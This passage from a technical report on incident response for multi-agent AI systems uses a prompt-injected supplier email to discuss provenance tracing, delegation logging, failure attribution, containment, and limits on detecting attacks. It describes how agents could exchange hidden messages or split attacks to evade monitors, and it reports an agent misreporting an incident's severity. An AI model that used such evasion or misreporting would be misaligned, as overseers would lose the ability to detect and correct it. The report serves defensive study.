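and the complete records about 118 gigabytes. A company with 1,000 runs a day and 64 actions per run would need only about 16 megabytes a day for the extra fields.

The main benefit is less work writing searches. Mishra and Sharad estimate that answering a typical question about one delegation takes 6 to 14 steps (such as matching user names between tools) with ordinary logs and 1 to 3 with theirs. They counted the steps in their own search plans and did not time any investigators. The searches ran about equally fast with both kinds of logs. After an alarm, fewer steps could still help an investigator quickly establish what an agent touched.

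### Where the remedy stops

For actions that pass through the gateway, the new records have an ambiguity of 1 and a recall of 100%. The design guarantees these scores, because the gateway records the answer that the other methods have to infer. The test therefore shows how inaccurate those inferences can be, on mostly simulated data, but not how well the gateway would work in a company. Mishra and Sharad work for a company that sells log software, so they have an interest in showing that ordinary logs are inadequate.

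Incomplete coverage is a more serious limit. In the simulation, each tool call had an 80% chance of passing through the gateway, so recall over all actions would be closer to 80% than to 100%. If calls bypass the gateway independently, the chance of a complete record of a ten-action delegation is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Mishra and Sharad suggest comparing the records with a list of the company's tools, so that a tool with no records stands out. That would help with tools that are normally in constant use, but an agent may have no reason to use most of its tools on a given job, in which case a lack of records is only weak evidence that calls bypassed the gateway.

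The gateway could also record a genuine delegation for the wrong job. Suppose the coordinator holds delegations from both the clerk and the finance manager. An injected instruction might lead it to present the finance manager's when it requests the bank change. The gateway can verify that the delegation exists and that the coordinator may use it, but it does not read the prompt, so it has no way to notice the switch. Mishra and Sharad's check for forged numbers would also miss it, because that check looks for one delegation attached to several people, and this delegation would be attached to only one.

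A dishonest employee could instead divide the work into many small delegations. In Mishra and Sharad's example, ten delegations each authorize reading one sensitive document and an eleventh authorizes sharing, so no single delegation looks alarming. Grouping delegations by the person they came from would put these eleven together, but it would also include all of that person's legitimate work.

A correct record shows whose authority an agent used, but not whether that person intended the action. If a supplier's email tricks an agent working on the purchasing clerk's job into making the bank change, the gateway correctly attributes the change to the clerk's delegation. A manager who reads "purchasing clerk" beside the change could easily conclude that the clerk ordered it.

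### Standards for agent identity

A gateway run by one company cannot attach its delegation numbers to records that other companies keep. For those records to show the delegation, the agents' credentials would have to carry it in a form that all the companies accept. Most current proposals build on OAuth, a standard that lets software use a person's account without the person's password. The software instead presents a *token*, a small signed file that specifies what the software may do.

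An existing extension, RFC 8693, adds a token field called "act" for the party acting on someone's behalf. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) explains that a token identifying both the person and the agent lets a service log both. This would solve the problem of agents hidden behind employees' accounts, but it would not distinguish between two jobs that the same clerk gave the same agent, because both would be logged under the same two names.

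The "act" field can list a whole chain of agents, but *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three gaps. The field does not record the limits that applied at each hand-off. Only the server that issues the token writes the list, so the agents leave no evidence of their own that they delegated anything. There is also no standard way to pause and ask the user before one agent passes authority to another.

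They propose a second field with one signed entry for each hand-off. In their example, agent A lets agent B check the inventory of item 123 and nothing else. The server signs an entry that identifies both agents, the time and that limit. If B passes the work to a third agent, that agent's permission must be no broader than B's. A can also sign the entry, in which case neither A nor the server could invent it alone or later deny it. A hijacked agent could still sign, so the signature is evidence that A delegated the work but not that anyone wanted A to do so.

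The draft proposal covers only straight chains. When a coordinator splits a job between two agents and both pass their results to a third, two lines of authority meet. The proposal leaves this case to later work. This is a substantial gap for multi-agent systems, where one agent often combines the work of several others.

Asking the user could also lead people to approve requests without reading them, a risk that NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* raises too. The records would then contain a valid approval for every step, although the person had considered none of them.

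None of this is a finished standard. Liu and colleagues' draft has no formal standing at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, and it expires on December 8, 2026. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) is a separate proposal for tokens that cross company boundaries. An earlier proposal, the IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, would have required an agent to be named when it asked for a user's consent, but it has expired.

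*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) has got further by describing how to apply existing standards to agents instead of proposing a new protocol. Its authors include engineers from OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and Okta, and an IETF working group has adopted it.

In the United States, NIST is working on the same problem. In February, it asked the public how to tie an agent's actions to a person's authorization, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). In October, it published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, these call for each agent to have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and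 a record of its actions that it cannot alter. NIST accepts that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten.

A practical guide with tested examples is yet to come, and NIST's project was still collecting comments in November. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity work, told a conference that standards are normally much more mature when such a project begins. For now, a company that wants to record delegations in its logs has to define the fields itself, and may have to convert them when a standard arrives.

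## After an alarm, how are the source and extent found and the attack contained?

Records of cause and authority become useful once someone suspects an attack. In the purchasing example, suspicion arises on Friday, when the real supplier calls to ask for its money. The company then has to confirm that an attack took place, find where it entered and everything it touched (its *extent*), and stop it without destroying evidence or useful work.

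Time spent on one of these tasks can delay the others. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), a general guide to handling security incidents, advises organizations to balance a quick recovery against a more thorough investigation, and to estimate the extent of an incident and then refine the estimate. The company can therefore hold further payments to this supplier on Friday, long before anyone has traced the attack.

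### Confirming the attack and saving the evidence

NIST advises doing a short review to verify that an incident has occurred, and taking reports from outsiders seriously. Here one call to the supplier is enough, because it knows whether it changed banks. Staff should use a number they had before Monday, since an attacker who changed the account number may have changed the phone number too. An alarm from a detector is harder to confirm, because there may be nobody who can say whether it is correct.

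Some evidence disappears quickly. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) proposes an *order of volatility* for AI systems, which ranks evidence by how urgently investigators should collect it. In the purchasing system, the text in each agent's context would probably come first, because the system trims it as it grows and a restart erases it. Shared memory would come next, since agents keep writing to it, while stored logs can usually wait.

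After an incident, the company can't count on recreating the conditions that led to it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points out that agents combine tools, other agents and data sources as they run, so those conditions may never have existed during testing.

### Backward from the payment, forward from the email

A *backward trace* starts from the harm and follows each recorded dependency to its source. A *forward trace* starts from the suspected entry and follows everything that used it. A provenance graph supports both.

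An investigator traces the €18,400 payment back to version 2 of the supplier record, then to the coordinator's task message, the note in shared memory and the supplier's email. The trace ends there because the email came from outside. The invoice also fed into the payment, but it supplied the amount, not the account.

For the forward trace, suppose that on Tuesday the coordinator also used the note in a weekly summary of supplier changes and saved the summary to shared memory. Suppose too that a second invoice from the same supplier, for €6,200, is scheduled for next Wednesday's payment run.

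| What to distrust | How it depends on the email | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Note in shared memory | The email agent wrote it from the email | Save a copy, then remove it |
| Task message | The coordinator wrote it from the note | Keep it as evidence |
| Supplier record, version 2 | The database agent wrote it from the task message | Restore version 1 |
| Payment of €18,400 | It used version 2 | Ask the bank to recall it |
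| Queued payment of €6,200 | It will use version 2 | Hold it |
| Tuesday's summary | The coordinator wrote it from the note | Save a copy, remove it, and check any work that used it |

Suppose the system failed to record one event, the coordinator reading the note on Monday at 9:13. The backward trace stops at the coordinator, which seems to have made up the account number. The forward trace finds the note and Tuesday's summary but misses the other four items. Staff might then replace a coordinator that was working normally, clean the shared memory, and let the €6,200 go to the attacker on Wednesday.

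A careful investigator could still notice that the coordinator's message contains an account number with no recorded source. Searching the other records for that number would lead to the note, but the link would be an inference.

Even with a complete record of reads and writes, staff must decide how much to distrust. The email agent still had the email in its context when it wrote its next few notes. If it writes ten notes a day and kept the email in context through Tuesday, up to 19 other notes could reflect the hidden instruction. Tracing only the false account number would miss these notes. Staff can check them against the emails they summarize instead of deleting them, though this takes longer.

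### Entry points in an earlier session

A backward trace can also stop too early, at something that only looks like the source. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) defines the *compromise entry point* as the function call that first brought malicious content into an application, identified by its name, file and line number.

In one of their cases, an attacker sent a crafted chat message to Quivr, an application that answers questions using stored documents and past chats. Quivr saved the result in its memory, then retrieved the false information in a later session and repeated it to the user. The analyst traced the wrong answer back to the function that reads the chat history.

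That function was not the entry point. A tool did the tracing, but the analyst had to decide that the first result was incomplete. Writing to the memory directly would have required login details, the right database table and the right embedding model, so the analyst judged that the attacker had more likely used the chat window. The analyst then ran a second trace backward from the memory, which led to the function that receives users' messages.

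Finding the exact call that let an attack in can be slow with logs alone. In the application GPT-Researcher, 1,895 calls could have admitted outside content, and log evidence narrowed them only to 1,518. Origin, a tool by Cai and colleagues, groups code by the kind of information source it handles, so an analyst can ask about memory or outside input as a whole. In each of eight incidents, it narrowed the search to one candidate, which was correct. Origin only covers applications whose code fixes the order of the work, which excludes agents that decide for themselves what to do next.

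### Automated attribution of failures

Most research on automated tracing studies ordinary failures. *Attribution* here means identifying the agent and the step that made a run fail. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the benchmark that most later work uses. It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems.

The target is the *decisive error*. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾ be the same run with agent i's action at step t corrected and the later steps adjusted to follow from it. The action is a decisive error if

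Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0

If several actions qualify, the earliest counts. Three experts labeled the runs by judgment, without running corrected versions. They spent about 84 hours in total and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their initial labels.

In the original tests, GPT-4o named the right agent in 53.5% of cases when it read the whole log at once. It named the right step in only 14.2% of cases when a different prompt showed it the log one step at a time, and in even fewer when it read the whole log. Methods from 2026 do much better. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the benchmark's long logs (5 to 130 steps) and short logs (at most 10 steps).

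| Method | Agent, long | Step, long | Agent, short | Step, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| GPT-4o, whole log at once (2025) | 53.4 | 3.5 | 51.1 | 13.5 |
| EMFA, using GPT-4o | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, plain prompt | 67.9 | 35.7 | 65.1 | 52.4 |
| Claude Opus 5, plain prompt | 82.1 | 35.7 | 66.7 | 50.8 |
| CORRECT | 58.6 | 20.7 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
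| CORRECT with DuoTrace | 72.4 | 31.0 | 72.2 | 58.7 |

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes EMFA, a method that works backward from the visible failure to collect the steps that fed into it. EMFA then goes through those steps in order, marking where an error arises, where an agent passes it on and where an agent corrects it. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. Finally, a model judges which of up to four candidate corrections would have prevented the failure.

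The plain-prompt results in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggest that a newer model with a simple prompt can find the step about as well as an elaborate method built on GPT-4o. But the comparison is rough, because the test apparently covered half the logs (all the percentages are multiples of 1/28 or 1/63) and a single long log changes a score by 3.6 points.

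Zheng, Wu and colleagues also found that small models' internal activations contain more information about a failure than their answers do. With the best prompt, Qwen 7B named the right step in 14.3% of short logs, while a simple classifier applied to its activations found the step in 47.6%. This method requires access to the model's internals.

### Filtering the log before judging it

Long logs give a judge many irrelevant steps to read. DuoTrace, from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, removes most of them first. It learns from successful runs to compress and reconstruct each step, using both the text and the order in which steps call one another. A step that it reconstructs badly is unusual. It standardizes these errors within each run to give a score Z, then ranks steps by

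R = Z + α × max(0, Z − Z of the step that called it)

The added term favors the step where behavior first changes. Suppose α is 1 and a normal step with Z = 0.1 calls step A, which has Z = 1.5. Step A then calls step B, which inherits the problem and has Z = 1.6. Step A scores 1.5 + 1.4 = 2.9 and step B scores 1.6 + 0.1 = 1.7, so A ranks higher even though B is slightly more unusual.

DuoTrace keeps the top 20% of steps, along with the steps that called them and the steps they called directly, and gives this shorter log to a language model or another attribution method. The filter improved all six methods that the researchers tried. The best combination, DuoTrace with CORRECT, identified the right agent in 72.3% of all Who&When cases and the right step in 50.0%. The filter also cut CORRECT's time on the long logs from 81 to 33 minutes.

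Results on other data varied widely. On runs from the LongRCA benchmark whose steps do not form a simple tree, the same combination named the agent in 76.2% of cases and the step in 61.9%. On that benchmark's RealWorld set, it named the agent in 68.8% of cases and the step in 22.9%. *BLADE* (2026) reports averages of 66.8% for the agent and 57.6% for the step over five sets of failures. On the same sets, a model shown the whole log found the step 52.0% of the time.

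### Why the step is harder to name than the agent

An answer gets credit for naming the right agent even if it picks the wrong step. If four agents take 15 steps each, a random guess has a 1 in 4 chance of naming the right agent and a 1 in 60 chance of naming the right step. Some agents also fail more than others. In the system that produced Who&When's long logs, the web-browsing agent made the largest number of decisive errors.

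The larger difficulty is that one error makes later steps wrong too. DuoTrace's results on the long logs show this. Its filter ranked the right step in the top 20% in 91.4% of cases, but the judge in the best method using that filter chose it in only 31.0%.

Poor records also limit how well a judge can attribute failures. Who&When's logs contain what the agents wrote but not their inputs. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) found that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures in Who&When from these logs. The paper's own benchmark includes the inputs and lets researchers rerun the system with changes. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) reports that using the full traces from that benchmark improved attribution by up to 76.5%.

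### A failure's cause and an attacker's entry

Even perfect attribution of the failure might not identify the attack's entry point. In the purchasing system, the email agent was supposed to read the supplier's email, so there was no mistake to correct at that step. The decisive error might be saving the bank details as fact, or assigning the update without asking for confirmation. The company can use that error to decide which behavior to fix, but it needs the entry point to know which email to examine and which sender's other messages to look for.

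Attribution methods also usually examine only one run. Wednesday's payment run has no error for them to find, because the payment agent followed the record correctly. Anomaly scores would not help much either, because every entry in the purchasing log looks normal. Zhang, Wang and colleagues warn that DuoTrace measures how unusual a step is, not whether it caused the failure, and may discard failures that look normal.

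An attack can even succeed without making the task fail. If an agent persuades another to reveal private data and then completes the task correctly, a program that looks for the cause of a wrong answer has no wrong answer to trace.

### Finding a malicious agent without a coordinator

In *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026) tested attribution on deliberate attacks. In the systems they studied, an agent does part of a task, decides what remains, and passes that to another agent of its choice. Different people may run the agents, and nobody sees the whole task while it is under way.

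The researchers had each agent sign its message and link it to the previous one in a hash chain, which a user can give to an auditor. The auditor, a language model, checks the signatures and then reads the task the agent received at each step, the part it chose to do, its result, and the work it passed on. The auditor also gets the number of steps and the total time, but it cannot see the agents' reasoning or private memories.

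The researchers tried 13 attacks on teams of four agents, with 20 tasks and five trials of each. The attacks aimed to produce wrong answers, waste time and money, or steal information. On average, the malicious agent was among those blamed in 98% of cases. Signature and chain checks caught four kinds of attack during the run, but each time they blamed two agents, one innocent. For the other nine kinds, the auditor named one agent and took 3.33 seconds on average.

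The instructions given to the auditor made a large difference. The researchers compared three sets on seven of the attacks.

| Auditor's instructions | Malicious agent named | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Find the agent whose mistake caused the failure (adapted from Who&When) | 64% | 4.18 s |
| Find the agent pursuing one of three kinds of attacker's goal | 96% | 3.42 s |
| The same, with short descriptions of the attacks | 97% | 3.37 s |

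The gap was widest when one agent extracted another's stored memories. The instructions based on Who&When found the culprit in 14% of these cases, while the other two found it in all of them. This is direct evidence that looking for a mistake and looking for an attacker are different tasks. The second auditor did worst on attacks that corrupted an intermediate result, at 83%, perhaps because each agent held information that the auditor could not check.

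The auditor's instructions state that exactly one agent is malicious, so it will blame an honest agent if there was no attack. The study therefore has no false-alarm rate, and a company should confirm an attack before using such an auditor. The tests also excluded colluding agents, and none of the attacks tried to mislead the auditor.

### When agents report on themselves

A signature proves which agent sent a report but not that the report is true. If an agent invents a search result, the false result appears in the trace with a valid signature. The auditor can detect it only if it conflicts with something else in the trace.

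Malicious agents may also withhold messages or submit incomplete histories. If one agent rejects another's message, claiming that the signature is invalid, the auditor cannot tell whether the sender sent a bad message or the recipient is making a false accusation. Laws and colleagues therefore blame the link between the two agents. If a task disappears before its deadline, the auditor asks every agent for the longest trace it saw and blames the last link in it. Their proof that one of the two agents on a blamed link must be malicious assumes that messages between honest agents always arrive.

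Over many tasks, a malicious agent should appear on more of the blamed links than its honest partners. After a single incident, though, the company may have to isolate both agents on a blamed link. The company has stronger proof if it finds that an agent signed two different messages for the same step of the same task, since an honest agent never does so.

### Comparing ways to contain the attack

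*SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (2026) recommends isolating a suspected agent by revoking its credentials, blocking its outgoing traffic, freezing its queues and saving a copy of its working environment. In a system with several agents, the company must also decide how far to extend the isolation. The table compares five responses to the purchasing attack, starting on Friday.

| Response | What it stops | What it leaves | Cost |
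|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the payment agent | The queued €6,200 and all other payments | The false note and supplier record | Little until Wednesday, then late payments to every supplier |
| Cut the email agent's link to shared memory | New false notes from emails | False notes already in memory | Staff must pass on delivery dates themselves |
| Revoke the clerk's delegation and its descendants | Further work on the clerk's job by the email and database agents | The payment job, which the accounts manager authorized | Delivery dates go out of date |
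| Restore shared memory to Sunday night | Reuse of the false note and Tuesday's summary | The supplier record, which is in a separate database, and anything still in an agent's context | The week's genuine notes |
| Halt everything | All further actions by the agents | False data already stored and money already sent | All the agents' work stops, and shutting them down may erase evidence |

No single response both stops the next payment and removes the false data. Pausing the payment agent is a good start because the next run is five days away. Holding only payments to recently changed accounts would disrupt even less, if the company has a control outside the agent that can do it. Halting everything makes more sense when agents are spreading an attack and nobody knows which ones it has reached. CASPIAN can suggest where such an attack began while it is still under way, but it is sometimes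 wrong.

Revoking the clerk's delegation stops that job at every agent that has received it, including those the investigator hasn't found yet, but it does not stop the payment job.

Restoring memory from an earlier copy also discards legitimate notes. If four agents each write ten notes a day, going back to Sunday night discards about 200 notes to remove two false ones. Removing only the false notes saves the rest, but relies on a complete forward trace. A full restoration doesn't need the trace, but the copy must be from before the attack began. If the attacker had planted an earlier instruction the previous Friday, Sunday's copy would contain it too.

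### An attack that outlives the first agent

Suppose the company identifies the email agent as the first one affected and replaces it with a fresh copy. The false note is still in shared memory, where every agent, including the new one, can read it, so the attack can continue without the original email. If there is a 20% chance each working day that some agent reads the note and acts on it, the chance that this happens within five working days is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The Quivr attack persisted in the same way, through a stored chat.

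The order of the cleanup therefore matters. If staff clean the memory while the agents are running, an agent that still has the false account number in its context may write it back. If they restart the agents first, the new copies may read the note before anyone removes it. A safer order is:

1. Pause every agent that may have read the false data, and block writes to shared memory.
2. Save the agents' contexts, the memory and the logs.
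3. Remove the false notes and restore the supplier record.
4. Restart the agents with empty contexts.

Agents may also have left files or scheduled jobs that run without them, as in Bao and colleagues' delayed attack, so staff need to search for those before step 4.

These steps follow from how the system works, and the attribution studies did not test them. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists cleaning up poisoned memory, reversing dependent changes and notifying others affected among the areas that still need research.

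In May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. In a passage quoted by TinyFish, the agencies tell organizations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. A database that keeps old versions lets the company reverse changes to the supplier record. The company may not be able to recover the €18,400, because only the banks can return it, so it should call its bank before it finishes the trace.

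### Testing the repair

NIST recommends using set criteria to decide when to begin recovery, and these should account for the disruption that recovery causes. For the purchasing company, one criterion could be that the same attack no longer works. *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* suggests turning each incident into a test of this. Staff could send the original email to an isolated copy of the repaired system and check that it no longer changes a bank account without an employee's approval.

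One test in which the attack fails would prove little, because the agents may respond differently each time. If the attack still worked in 10% of runs, ten tests would all miss it about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Reducing that chance below 5% takes 29 tests. Staff would also need to repeat the tests with reworded emails, since the attacker can change the wording.

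## What stays hidden even with complete records?

Tracing and repair can begin only once someone suspects an attack, and some attacks may raise no suspicion. The system may never have recorded the evidence, as with the delegation behind Monday's change of bank details. Collecting more telemetry solves that problem, but it does not help when the evidence is recorded in a form that nobody can interpret, or when an attack leaves the same records as harmless work.

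The second arose in a test by Hu and Wang. A monitor that received every fragment of a divided attack but did not know how the attacker had disguised them blocked none of 50 attacks, while a monitor that knew the type of disguise blocked all 50. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, report that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes reasoned in strangely chosen words, and it is unclear whether this was a harmless habit or a code. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues raise the possibility that agents could exchange internal numerical states instead of text, in which case people would be unable to read even a complete copy of the messages.

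### The case for undetectable threats

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, argue that some threats belong to the third kind. Cooperation between agents often depends on detecting bad behavior and avoiding or punishing whoever is responsible. But researchers have shown that agents can send hidden messages, and that some attacks look like normal events to outside observers. An attacker can also hide harmful behavior inside a model so that even inspecting its internals does not reveal it. Hammond and colleagues warn that such methods could quickly destabilize cooperation if nobody addresses them.

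Schroeder de Witt and colleagues distinguish attacks that a monitor can detect by combining signals from the whole system from those that stay undetectable "even under full observability". Defenses based on detection cannot stop the second group, so the researchers want security to rest partly on other measures. They leave the formal treatment to later work and for now rely on separate results about messages, models and attacks, not a single proof about multi-agent systems.

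### Why identical records defeat every detector

The underlying mathematics is short. Let x be the full record of a run, and let D(x) be the probability that a detector flags it. If attacks produce record x with probability A(x) and normal work produces it with probability N(x), then

detection rate = Σ A(x) D(x)

false-alarm rate = Σ N(x) D(x)

If attacks and harmless runs produce records with the same distribution, a detector that relies on those records flags both at the same rate. A detector that catches 90% of attacks then also flags 90% of harmless runs. This holds however the detector works, so a more capable model would not help.

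If A and N differ slightly, subtracting the second line from the first gives

detection rate − false-alarm rate = Σ (A(x) − N(x)) D(x) ≤ δ

where δ is the total variation distance between attacks and normal work. The sum is largest when the detector flags exactly those records that are more probable in an attack, and that largest value is δ. This is the limit that Hu and Wang apply to single fragments, but it holds equally for complete records.

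If δ is 0.05 and the company tolerates false alarms on 1% of harmless runs, no detector can catch more than 6% of attacks. Suppose 5% of attacks leave a record that normal work never produces, while the rest look normal. A detector that flags this record, plus a random 1% of all others, catches just under 6% of attacks. AUROC has a similar ceiling, which *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) gives as ½ + δ − δ²/2. With δ = 0.05, that is about 0.55, barely better than the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

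Attacks are harder to detect when normal work is varied. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) shows this for software that looks for AI-written essays, and the same argument can be applied to agents. Suppose 10% of a company's harmless runs come from jobs whose records are within 0.05 of an attack's. A detector that catches 80% of attacks must then flag at least 75% of those runs, or 7.5% of all harmless runs. Garland suggests building a profile of each student's writing. The equivalent for agents would be to record which job each agent was working on and compare its behavior with earlier runs of that job.

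### Where the limit stops

Small differences add up over repeated attacks. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) calculate in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that reliable detection takes on the order of 1/δ² independent samples, where δ is the distance between the two distributions being compared. That is about 400 samples when δ is 0.05. Detection remains impossible with any number of samples only if the distributions are identical.

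This helps less against an attacker who needs only one success, like the one who emailed the purchasing company. The calculation also assumes that all 400 samples come from the same source. If only one sample in ten came from the attacker, the difference would shrink to 0.005 and the number of samples needed would rise to about 40,000. Linking an attacker's sessions before testing them would make detection much easier.

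Records may still be distinguishable when a detector does no better than chance, because, as Garland points out, the detector may be poor. For instance, another check caught the disguised fragments that got past the AgentDojo detector.

The limit also depends on what the records include. A harmful attack eventually changes something, even if only a supplier's bank balance. Anwar and colleagues therefore look for hidden messages through their effects. They compare the agent that receives a message with a *sentinel*, a trusted agent of similar ability that does not know the code. Suppose a message raises the receiver's success at a task from 50% to 80%, but raises the sentinel's only from 50% to 60%. The receiver gains 30 percentage points and the sentinel gains 10, which suggests that two thirds of the message's useful content is hidden from the sentinel.

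Unlike older tests for hidden messages, this method doesn't need a collection of text known to be innocent. It can work even when the text looks ordinary. But it requires a task that the auditor can score, and a sentinel that is merely less capable could create a gap even when there is no code. The effect may also appear only when the harm occurs.

### How strong are the assumptions?

Perfectly hidden messages normally require the sender and receiver to share a secret key beforehand, although later research has relaxed this requirement. Hidden triggers require someone to tamper with the model. A company that controls where its models come from and how its agents are set up therefore has some protection against both. Neither precaution would stop agents from coordinating through the order of true, readable statements, a method described in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses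 in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026).

Evidence about what models can hide without help is changing quickly. *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* found that models could not hide short messages from a monitor under ordinary conditions, but could with extra help, such as a private place to work and an agreed code. In February 2026, *NEST* reported that leading models could hide only the simplest reasoning, in toy counting tasks. By June, *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Rippin and Marshall, 2026) had concluded that the main obstacle for capable agents with tools was agreeing on a method, not carrying it out.

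Much less is known about deployed systems. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) notes that two of the main earlier studies of secret collusion assumed simpler settings than ones where agents use tools over many sessions. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues say the threats they study have not yet been widely observed, but this is only mildly reassuring because undetectable attacks would go unobserved even if they were happening.

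One response is to rewrite everything that agents send one another, to disrupt hidden messages without having to detect them. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues report a test of this on ChatDev, a team of agents that writes software. The team succeeded in 15 of 50 attempts without rewriting but in only 3 or 4 with it, and some capacity for hidden messages remained.

### Limiting harm without finding the attacker

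Hammond and colleagues suggest studying how to limit the harm an adversary can do while undetected. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues call for limits on permissions, resources, shared state and how agents interact. These limits apply to every run, so they do not depend on recognizing an attack. The table shows how the purchasing company could use them.

| Limit | Example | What can still go wrong | Cost |
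|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The database agent cannot change bank details until an employee approves | False delivery dates, which the agent may still enter | An employee handles every change |
| Spending limit | At most €5,000 goes to an account in the 30 days after a change | Theft of smaller amounts | Large genuine invoices wait |
| Separation of duties | One employee phones the supplier and another releases the first payment | Both employees rely on the same false information | Two people's time |
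| Shared memory | The database agent cannot read notes based on outside emails | The false details arrive by another route | Genuine updates need a separate route too |

Software outside the agent has to enforce these limits. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI tools that test computer systems for weaknesses, notes that an agent can ignore a limit written into its instructions. If separate software checks every action before it runs, the limit holds even when an attacker fully controls the agent.

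That software's effectiveness also depends on what it checks. *RuntimeTickets* (2026) tested agents with malicious *skills* (add-on packages of instructions). An ordinary list of permitted actions let through 75% of the attacks in which agents tried to send something on the attacker's behalf. Checking each message against the user's task stopped all of these attacks and blocked no harmless runs.

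Harm done through permitted actions is harder to prevent. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) found that strictly enforcing the limits of each delegation added no delay and stopped agents from exceeding them. But an agent could still misreport how serious its own incident was, which occasionally hindered another agent.

Spending limits also need an overall ceiling. With the €5,000 limit in the table, an attacker who changed 40 suppliers' accounts could still take €200,000. *AGATE* (2026), which presents a system for controlling agents' actions, acknowledges that separate budgets for separate permissions do not create an overall limit. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) proposes dividing one budget among agents so that none can duplicate its share and a compromised agent can waste only what it received.

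*Mind the Web* (2025) notes that rate limits curb sustained abuse but may not prevent a single action with a large impact. An agent can leak a password in one message, which any rate limit would allow and nobody can take back. A company therefore has to keep passwords away from agents that do not need them.

Separation of duties depends on the parties being independent of one another. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) proposes identifying every combination of parties that could together cause a protected action. The paper was written by employees of the company whose product it analyzes, but it acknowledges that a hidden power or relationship can change the result. For instance, an altered phone number would let the attacker answer the confirmation call.

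### What the limits cost

If forty suppliers change banks in a month and each confirmation call takes ten minutes, the calls take almost seven hours. The company would probably accept that, because the calls would have prevented the theft of €18,400 even if nobody had recognized the email as an attack. It might not accept a call to confirm every delivery date.

Automatic limits can also block useful work. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives each agent a budget for risky access. A budget that is too small makes the agent useless, while one that is too large gives little protection. An attacker can use up the budget to stop legitimate work. The proposed remedy is to ask the agent's owner for approval when the budget runs out, but this takes the owner's time and may lead to careless approvals.

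The same design stops a session from publishing anything once it has combined outside text with private data. This closes a common route for leaks, but it also prevents a programmer from moving private code into a public project for legitimate reasons, unless the owner makes an exception. AGATE's controls blocked at least one action in 6 of 11 harmless scenarios, though its report does not give the share of tasks that failed as a result. Its limits on shared memory cover only the usual ways of writing to it, so a separate control would be needed to stop an agent from making the same change through a system command.

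### Attackers who fall short of the ideal

Someone could object that these limits have definite drawbacks, while the attacker they are meant to stop may exist only in theory. Real attackers make mistakes, reuse text and rarely know exactly what normal work looks like. Disguise can also weaken an attack. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues cite research on *spoofing* (misleading other traders in a financial market) which found that versions adapted to evade better detectors also became less effective.

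This is a good reason to keep improving detectors, since most attackers will probably leave some trace. But an attacker can benefit from the limit on detection without hiding every trace. With δ = 0.5, halfway between identical and completely different records, the best possible detector misses at least 49% of attacks if it may flag only 1% of harmless runs. A company that cannot tolerate one such miss needs a control that works without an alarm, such as the phone call before a bank change.

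## How well are deployed agents monitored in practice?

Published incidents suggest that companies often record what their agents do without reviewing the records in time. In several cases from 2026, the evidence sat in a company's own files for weeks or months, and the affected organizations noticed nothing. Only one of the main incidents below clearly involved a group of agents whose division of labor hid an attack.

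These cases can't show how common such failures are, because companies can publish only what they find. Most of the detailed accounts also come from one company, Anthropic, reporting on its own models.

| Incident | What happened | When someone noticed | Who noticed, and from which record | Why it went unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | A state-backed group used Claude agents to attack about 30 organizations | Mid-September 2025; start date not published | Anthropic; record not specified | Dividing the work among agents helped to hide it |
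| Meta, March 2026 | An employee followed an agent's faulty advice and exposed data to unauthorized staff | After about two hours | Unclear | Neither interaction between agents nor volume: one agent and one person |
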